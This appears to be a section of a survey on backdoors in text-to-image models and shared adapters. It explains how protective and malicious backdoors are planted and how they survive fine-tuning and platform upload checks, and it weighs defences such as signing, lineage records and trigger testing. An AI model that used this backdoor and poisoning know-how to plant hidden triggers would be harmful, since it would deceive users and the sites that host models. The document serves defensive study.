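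*THEMIS* reports nearly the same figures for the older model as the 2023 paper reports for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *THEMIS* is probably right about which model produced them, because the 2023 paper describes embeddings of 1,280 numbers, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's embeddings have 768. The two papers therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

A single vector can encode only a limited amount of information. When Wu and colleagues gave each of three groups of blocked words its own target, the protection rates were still 94% to 100%, but the vector learned a compromise between the targets, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the teapot. This hardly matters for the blocked images, which only need to be harmless. But longer lists of blocked words also reduced the likeness of the permitted images. Using three vectors per identifier helped.

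The block worked almost regardless of where the word appeared in the prompt, and when the blocked phrase was "on fire", "fire" alone activated it in 99.5% of images. Triggering on related words makes the block harder to avoid, but it can also affect harmless requests. A request for a picture of the tower behind a fire engine might well produce a teapot instead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method blocks too much, but say they worry more about blocking too little.

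They also tried to defeat their own protection. The rate stayed at 89% to 95% when they misspelled words, and at about 90% or higher when they altered the embedding or trained it further. Some substitute prompts brought back the fire, but the tower was then missing from the picture.

These tests assume that the user cannot train a new embedding. That is an odd assumption for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone can find photographs of it. The assumption is more plausible for a subject whose pictures are hard to get, such as a private person or an artist's unpublished character.

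### Protecting pictures from later personalisation

Concept censorship cannot help somebody whose photographs a stranger already has. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by changing the base model. In its scenario, a company receives a request from an individual or a government agency and plants a backdoor in its next model before releasing it. If somebody later uses DreamBooth to teach the model the protected person's face, the model draws Superman instead. Other versions remove the subject from the picture or add a warning sign. Personalisation on anyone else's photographs should work normally.

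The difficulty is that the user retrains the weights after the company has released them, on pictures that contradict the backdoor. PersGuard's training loss therefore has three terms:

$$L=L_{behaviour}+\lambda_1L_{prior}+\lambda_2L_{retention}$$

The behaviour term links the expected identifier to the target. In the Superman version, it trains the model to respond to "[V] person" the way a frozen clean copy responds to "Superman", using an approach similar to BadT2I's. The prior term preserves the ordinary meaning of "person", like DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss.

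The retention term is new:

$$L_{retention}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{train})-\epsilon\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy version of a protected photograph and $c_{train}$ is the caption that a user would probably give it. The user will later train the model to reduce this loss. If the company has already made it small, the user's training changes the model little, and the backdoor survives.

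In basic gradient descent, each step is proportional to the slope of the loss. For example, if the loss is $(w-5)^2$ for a single weight $w$, the slope is −8 at $w=1$ but only −0.2 at $w=4.9$, so a step from $w=4.9$ is 40 times smaller than one from $w=1$. Photographs of someone else start with a high loss, so training on them changes the weights more and should overwrite the backdoor.

This approach requires the company to train a public model on the very photographs it wants to protect, and the model might be able to reproduce them.

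### What survived the fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DreamBooth's collection of 30 subjects. The table shows how closely the personalised model's images resembled the user's photographs, measured with DINO. Scores should be low for protected subjects and high for all others.

| Base model | Protected subject | Another subject, same class | Another subject, different class |
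|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.888 |
| Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack | 0.811 | 0.733 | 0.816 |
| EvilEdit | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.815 |
| PersGuard, warning sign | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.888 |
| PersGuard, subject removed | 0.302 | 0.760 | 0.885 |
| PersGuard, subject replaced | 0.298 | 0.783 | 0.823 |

Huang and colleagues left open whether a backdoor survives when a user personalises the model again. The scores for the personalisation attack show that their own backdoor mostly did not, at least as Liu and colleagues adapted it. In a separate test on one subject, PersGuard also failed without its retention term. The likeness was 0.94 without the term and 0.77 with it, so the term clearly helped, but this subject was much harder to protect than average.

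The warning-sign version had an effect that Liu and colleagues did not intend. It lowered the likeness of unprotected subjects in the same class to about the same level as that of protected ones, so protecting one person's dog would also make images of other people's dogs less accurate. The other two versions avoided this. General image quality fell only slightly in all three, with FID rising from 12.4 to between 13.2 and 13.4.

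The protection depends heavily on what the company can predict, so Liu and colleagues also trained a broader version on a range of identifiers, class nouns and captions. The next table compares both versions with the best of four methods that make tiny changes to the photographs to disrupt training. The scores again measure likeness to the protected subject.

| What the company could not predict | Basic PersGuard | Broader PersGuard | Best method that alters photographs |
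|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| The user's wording | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| The user's photographs | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Basic PersGuard gave almost no protection when the wording changed. Liu and colleagues state that PersGuard's broader version gives the best protection in all three settings, but by this measure an older method, SimAC, did better when only the wording was unknown. PersGuard's advantage is with new photographs, which nobody has had a chance to alter.

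The protection also worked against LoRA, reducing likeness from 0.82 to 0.37, but was much weaker against Textual Inversion, reducing it only from 0.79 to 0.66. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PersGuard storing its backdoor in the denoising network, which Textual Inversion does not retrain.

In a test with five celebrities, one model protected all five faces. Likeness fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, and the images closely resembled the Superman target. The protection weakened slightly with many more faces.

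All these results come from personalisation runs a sixth as long as the training that planted the backdoor. The retention term only slows the loss of the backdoor, so the results may not hold for users who train for longer.

### Why put the protection in the weights?

The main argument for both designs is that the alternatives depend on cooperation from the person they are meant to stop. A user can remove a filter, or load an embedding into a base model from which nothing has been erased. Altered photographs help only if the user trains on the altered copies, and *Fragile by Design* (2026) reports that none of the existing defences of this kind withstood realistic attempts to remove the alterations.

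Protection built into a model's weights has not proved dependable either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, substantially weakened four related protections for image generators and image classifiers, and in some cases removed the protection entirely. They did not test PersGuard or *THEMIS*, but their results are a reason to distrust robustness tests run only by a method's own designers.

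In *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025), the owner of a picture sends it to a model provider, who returns a copy with an invisible pattern. If someone tries to edit that copy with the provider's model, the pattern activates a backdoor and the result is meaningless, such as a black image. This requires the owner and the provider to cooperate, and it has no effect on other companies' models. *GoodDiffusion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a model produce good images only for authorised requests. *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models* proposes a watermark for shared embeddings, which would help a site identify misusers afterwards but not block them.

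### Synonyms and unprotected models

A list of blocked words can never be complete. Wu and colleagues reply that the block extends to words with similar meanings, and that phrases further in meaning from the blocked word are less likely to produce the harmful image. Their measurements support this for synonyms, where protection rates rise with similarity and stay above roughly 85%. But this does not address harms the publisher never thought of. An embedding that blocks images of the tower on fire may still allow images of it collapsing in an earthquake. Wu and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the method prevents every unsafe image, and they leave the choice of words to the publisher.

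The publisher's choice of what to block can itself be harmful. One of the word groups in *THEMIS* concerned rebellion, and PersGuard accepts requests from government agencies. The same techniques could stop people from making satire or pictures of a protest.

PersGuard also does nothing if the user starts from a clean base model. Liu and colleagues concede this but consider it uncommon, because most malicious users lack the computing power to train a model from scratch and rely on public ones. This reply is weak because public models may be unprotected. They started from clean versions of Stable Diffusion that anyone can download, and a company cannot add protection to copies that people already have.

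This objection applies less to concept censorship because the protection is in the embedding. It still worked in 96% to 98% of images on two fine-tuned base models. But the publisher must want to restrict the embedding and have the training pictures. A sharing site cannot yet add the protection to someone else's upload.

### Would disclosure distinguish protection from attack?

The detectors described earlier can't distinguish a protective backdoor from any other. If a prompt asks for a burning tower and the model draws a teapot every time, BlackMirror should flag it, because the image consistently shows something that nobody requested. The weights don't show why the publisher planted the backdoor, so a user who repairs the model may remove a protection, and an attacker who is caught can claim that the backdoor was meant to protect someone.

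Liu and colleagues want future versions to resist detection and removal, but they also call for verified requests and transparent disclosure. These aims conflict because a technique that hides a protective backdoor from inspectors would hide a harmful one just as well, and disclosure makes hiding unnecessary.

Publishers could answer part of the objection by listing the blocked words and what they produce. Users would then know about the link, and an inspector could check an alarm against the list. Disclosure should weaken concept censorship only slightly, since Wu and colleagues' tests included users who knew the blocked words. Disclosure is harder for PersGuard, because a public list of protected people could expose those who asked for privacy, and users who want to avoid the protection would know which models to reject.

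But a truthful list can still be incomplete. Even if an inspector confirms that "on fire" produces a teapot, the publisher may have left a second trigger off the list, so the inspector still has to search for other backdoors.

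## What should people who share, host or download personalised weights do?

Sharing sites mostly check the file for malicious software and the sample pictures for prohibited content, rather than inspecting the weights themselves. Users and moderators therefore still depend largely on the uploader to tell them what an adapter does, which makes an incomplete list of triggers a bigger problem.

### What the sites record and scan

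Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 complete models on CivitAI in January 2025. The most popular adapter, a Textual Inversion embedding, had 594,253 downloads, and each of the top 30 had more than 150,000. The much larger Runpod figure given earlier, 868,069 adapters a month, is for adapters that people trained on CivitAI. Most of these presumably stay private, because the public collection grew by only about 8,500 a month on average between late 2022 and January 2025. On LibLib, Chen, Li and colleagues counted 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone in one month of mid-2025. Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind, including image adapters.

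CivitAI's developer page *Model versions* describes the public record for each release. The record includes the base model, the identifier (which the site calls a trigger word), a flag for models of real people, and the results of a virus scan and a second security scan. It also includes several hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents. With a strong hash such as SHA-256, changing even one number in the file produces a different string.

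CivitAI checks pictures separately, sorting them into five levels of explicitness using Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time somebody changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

None of these scans tests for hidden triggers. Chen, Li and colleagues say that current platforms inspect images rather than adapter weights, and that CivitAI and LibLib compare hashes to stop reposting rather than for safety. Lyu and colleagues say that model communities generally have no dedicated backdoor audits for adapters, but this is an assumption in their attack scenario, not a survey finding.

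Chen, Li and colleagues privately uploaded the PoisonLoRA adapters to CivitAI and LibLib for testing, and the adapters passed both platforms' upload checks. The researchers make no claims about later rescans, retrospective moderation or user reports. They contacted both platforms twice. Both acknowledged the findings, but neither gave a plan for dealing with them.

Researchers made those adapters themselves, as well as the ones used to test MasqLoRA and *LoRango*. These experiments show what somebody could upload, but they do not estimate how many backdoored image adapters are in circulation.

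### What the CivitAI study counted

The figure given earlier of 33,804 adapters of real people, 15.27% of the total, also comes from Wagner and Cetinic's study. It counts only adapters flagged as "person of interest" in CivitAI's own metadata. Wagner and Cetinic do not say whether uploaders, moderators or software set the flag.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) searched for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" and found a similar number, more than 34,000 from 2,804 accounts, with almost 15 million downloads in total. The two counts probably include many of the same models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

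Adapters that depict a real person without any label are missing from both counts. Some uploaders also disguise the names in file names, so Wagner and Cetinic first had to convert these back into ordinary letters. They then asked three language models who each person was and kept the answers on which the models agreed. This produced a list of 8,243 people, all of whom had some public record.

The 15.27% is therefore closer to a minimum for adapters of real people than to an estimate of how many uploaders hide something. A moderator can find the flagged adapters with a simple search, but those with a harmless label and no flag are harder to find.

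The adapter files contain better evidence of what uploaders leave out, because some training programs save the captions inside the file, where anyone can read them. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and found enough text in about 11,000 to tell what kind of software had written the captions. More than 70% of adapters matched programs trained on Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit tags. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category, and roughly 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors.

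A tag in the captions doesn't prove that the adapter produces images that match it, because automatic captioning software makes mistakes and one tag among hundreds may have little effect. But a trainer who captions pictures automatically may never read the captions, so the adapter can learn associations that its maker doesn't know about and therefore can't disclose in its description.

### A safe file can still contain a backdoor

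Downloaded weights carry two separate risks. The file may contain code that harms the user's computer, or the weights may produce images the user did not request. Almost all established safety measures address the first risk.

The code problem comes mainly from pickle, a format that Python programs use to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and a malicious one can run other code as soon as somebody loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns about this and says that the site lists the software components each pickle file tries to import. An earlier version of the page noted that ClamAV, Hugging Face's antivirus program at the time, does not detect pickle exploits, so the site added a separate scan. CivitAI also offers ClamAV scans, according to its *ModelClamScan*. Other formats can be dangerous too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives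 the example of Keras, a machine-learning library whose files can include layers with custom code.

*SafePickle* (2026) compares three defences. A scanner examines the file without running it. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks suspicious instructions, so a flaw in the loader can still let an attack through. The loader built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also blocks about 15% of the files on Hugging Face, including harmless ones. The third defence replaces pickle with a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers with a short text header and contains no instructions to run.

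Converting a poisoned adapter from pickle to safetensors doesn't remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. The conversion leaves the matrices $A$ and $B$ unchanged, so their product $BA$ is also unchanged and "cool car" still produces a cat.

Scan results may mislead users. The sample record in CivitAI's documentation shows "Success" for both security scans of a safetensors file. A user could easily take this as approval of the model, but the scans only check for malicious code. A label such as "no malicious code found" would be clearer and would take the site almost no effort to add.

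Users should still choose safetensors whenever they can. The format removes a serious risk and has almost no drawbacks, and converting a file to it doesn't make the images worse.

### Records that publishers can provide

A **training record** lists the pictures, captions, base model and software behind an adapter. It can reveal accidental associations, such as the sexual tags that Wagner and Cetinic found, and mismatches that somebody forgot to remove, such as pictures of a dog captioned "car". But a dishonest publisher can delete or falsify the record.

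A fuller record would include the training pictures, so that others could retrain the adapter and compare the results, though random variation in training would prevent an exact match. Publishing the pictures may be impossible, for example if they show a private person or belong to another artist. A list of captions is a reasonable minimum, since many training programs already save one.

A **signed file** lets users check where an adapter came from. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. Hugging Face supports signed changes to its repositories and suggests relying on them when loading pickle files.

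Signing can expose an altered copy that somebody passes off as a well-known creator's work. That matters for PoisonLoRA, which imitates popular adapters. But a backdoored file can still have a valid signature if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly merged in a poisoned adapter before signing. Signing takes little computation, but publishers must keep their keys safe, and users need a reliable way to find out which key belongs to whom. Creators who use pseudonyms can sign too, because a key can link several releases without revealing a name.

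**Lineage** is a record of the adapters that went into a merged file. It should give the hash and strength of each one, and merging software could write it automatically. If the tool simply added the updates together, a host can check the list by subtracting the named adapters:

$$R=\Delta W-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iB_iA_i$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the merged file's change to a weight matrix, $B_iA_i$ is the update from a listed adapter, $w_i$ is that adapter's strength, and $R$ is the part of the change that doesn't come from the listed adapters. Suppose two listed adapters change a particular weight by 4 and 2, and their strengths are 1 and 0.5. The merged change should be 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If the actual change is 5.3, the remaining 0.3 came from something other than those two adapters.

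A large remainder could come from an adapter missing from the list or from further training. It could also be harmless, because some tools compress the merged file to a lower rank, which changes the weights. The host therefore needs to know how the tool works and to keep copies of the original adapters, including any it has withdrawn from public view. The main benefit of a correct list is that if somebody later discovers that an adapter is poisoned, the host can find every file made from it. The list doesn't show that the adapters are safe.

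Chen, Li and colleagues also recommend provenance tracking of this kind, along with scanning the weights and running uploads in an isolated test environment to look for unusual behaviour.

### Tests that hosts and users can run

**Comparing an adapter with its base model** helps show whether the adapter caused something unexpected in an image. A user can generate the image with the adapter on and again with it off, keeping the prompt, starting noise and settings the same. If a Nike logo appears both times, the adapter is probably not responsible. One pair proves little, so the user should repeat the comparison with different starting noise, although each comparison doubles the number of images to generate.

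Hosts can also compare the weights directly with methods such as SCOPE. These methods may reveal an undisclosed person or style but can miss a rare second association, and the weight-based classifiers wrongly flag many clean files. Qiu and colleagues see their tool as a way to give human reviewers evidence, not to make decisions automatically.

The comparison also requires the right base model, and methods tested on one family of models may not work on another. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on older Stable Diffusion models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan, found that 35.9% of the shared adapters were for SDXL and 29.5% were for FLUX. That community is not typical, but its choices suggest that hosts need methods that work on more than the older models.

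**Testing common phrases** requires no access to the weights. The tester combines the adapter's identifier with everyday words and checks whether the images contain anything unrequested. If a backdoor shows its target in a share $p$ of triggered images, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to success rates reported earlier. It shows how many images a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the target, assuming the prompt contains the right trigger or the right adapters are loaded.

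| What the tester tries | Share of images with the target | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading link, trigger with the identifier | 98% | 1 |
| Misleading link, same adapter, trigger alone | 11% | 26 |
| Paired backdoor, both adapters loaded | 97.9% | 1 |
| Paired backdoor, first adapter alone | 3.8% | 78 |

Testers should therefore try each word both with and without the identifier, since either version can hide a backdoor.

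A basic test might use 100 common words and five images per word. At one image per second, this takes about eight minutes per adapter. If 8,500 new adapters arrive each month, one graphics card would take about 49 days to test them, so two cards could keep up. Even if CivitAI now receives ten times as many, it would need about 17 cards. Judging the images would probably cost more than generating them, because a person or a second model has to decide whether each unrequested object is suspicious or an ordinary mistake.

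A site could begin by testing its 30 most downloaded adapters, which account for at least 4.5 million downloads. This would take about four hours on one graphics card. It would not catch a new lookalike before it became popular, so the site should also test adapters whose downloads are rising quickly.

Phrase tests can find a backdoor triggered by "sportswear" or "cool", but they will almost certainly miss one triggered by a secret key. Missing such a backdoor matters less to most users than to the host, which may be distributing a tool for making prohibited images.

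**Testing actual combinations** is mainly a job for users, because a host cannot try every possible pair. Someone who always loads the same four adapters needs to test only that set, at their usual strengths. The paired backdoor in *LoRango* requires no trigger word, so ordinary prompts should reveal it quickly. If something odd appears, the user can remove one adapter at a time to find which are involved.

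Users have to repeat this test whenever they change the set, and even a small change in strength can matter for some backdoors. The test also fails if the user does not recognise the target as wrong. A user would notice a cat in place of a car, but may mistake a slightly different style for normal interference between adapters.

Users can make later repairs easier by keeping their adapters as separate files and saving the unmodified base model, which requires only some storage space.

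### Withdrawing a file after people have copied it

CivitAI can mark a model as taken down, which removes its files, download link and sample images from the public record. This stops new downloads from the site but does not affect copies on people's computers or other sites.

Such copies can spread quickly, as CivitAI's ban on models of real people showed. CivitAI announced the ban in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors and new legislation, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic note that Hugging Face's rules prohibit models that enable sexual exploitation, but enforcement depends on reports and large-scale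 moderation.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) also found that deleted models were still available through other links. On one platform it examined, 99.6% of the shared models had originally come from Hugging Face or CivitAI, and the original site had deleted 63.0% of them at least once. The study concludes that hosts should focus on preventing harmful models from being published instead of deleting them afterwards.

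Those figures may be too pessimistic for backdoors that deceive the user. People saved the banned models because they wanted them, whereas few would knowingly keep an adapter that inserts a misleading web address. Withdrawing such an adapter could work fairly well if the warning reached everyone who had the file. It would work less well for adapters with a secret key, because the people who use the key have a reason to keep the file.

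Hosts can use file hashes to send such warnings with little effort. CivitAI already lets users look up local files by hash, with up to 100 hashes per request for full records or 10,000 for identification numbers alone. But the service gives the same "not found" response for an unknown file and one from an unpublished release, so users can't treat a missing result as a warning. Hosts could instead publish a list of withdrawn hashes with the reason for each, and image-generation software could check it whenever a user loads an adapter. If the software downloaded the whole list, users wouldn't have to reveal which files they have.

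Such a list would miss merged adapters, since merging creates a new file with a new hash. Lineage records would let the host find these derivatives and notify the people who made them, but derivatives without such records would remain in circulation. The host could suspend downloads of the derivatives it finds, test each merged file with the known trigger at several strengths, and let the uploader rebuild it without the poisoned adapter. This would be fairer than deleting them all automatically, because an averaged merge may have disabled the backdoor and the uploader may have done nothing wrong.

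### What the law adds

Current law applies to this problem mostly through rules on images. Qiu and colleagues cite the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, approved in May 2025, which addresses intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the EU AI Act, which sets transparency requirements for deepfakes and other AI-generated content.

Removal rules help once somebody has found a harmful picture. Recraft, an image-generation company, promises in its *Take It Down Policy* to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But people can only report images they know about, so removal requests are unlikely to uncover an adapter that produces sexual images only in response to a secret key. Viewers can learn from an "AI-generated" label that a picture is artificial, but not that the word "sportswear" caused the logo on the shirt. As Qiu and colleagues describe them, neither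 law requires publishers to list an adapter's hidden associations.

The laws can still affect what hosts allow. 404 Media reports that CivitAI attributed its ban partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. But the ban may have made descriptions less reliable. Uploaders used to have a reason to label an adapter of a celebrity, because the label helped people find it. Now that label is likely to get the adapter removed, so uploaders have a reason to hide what it depicts.
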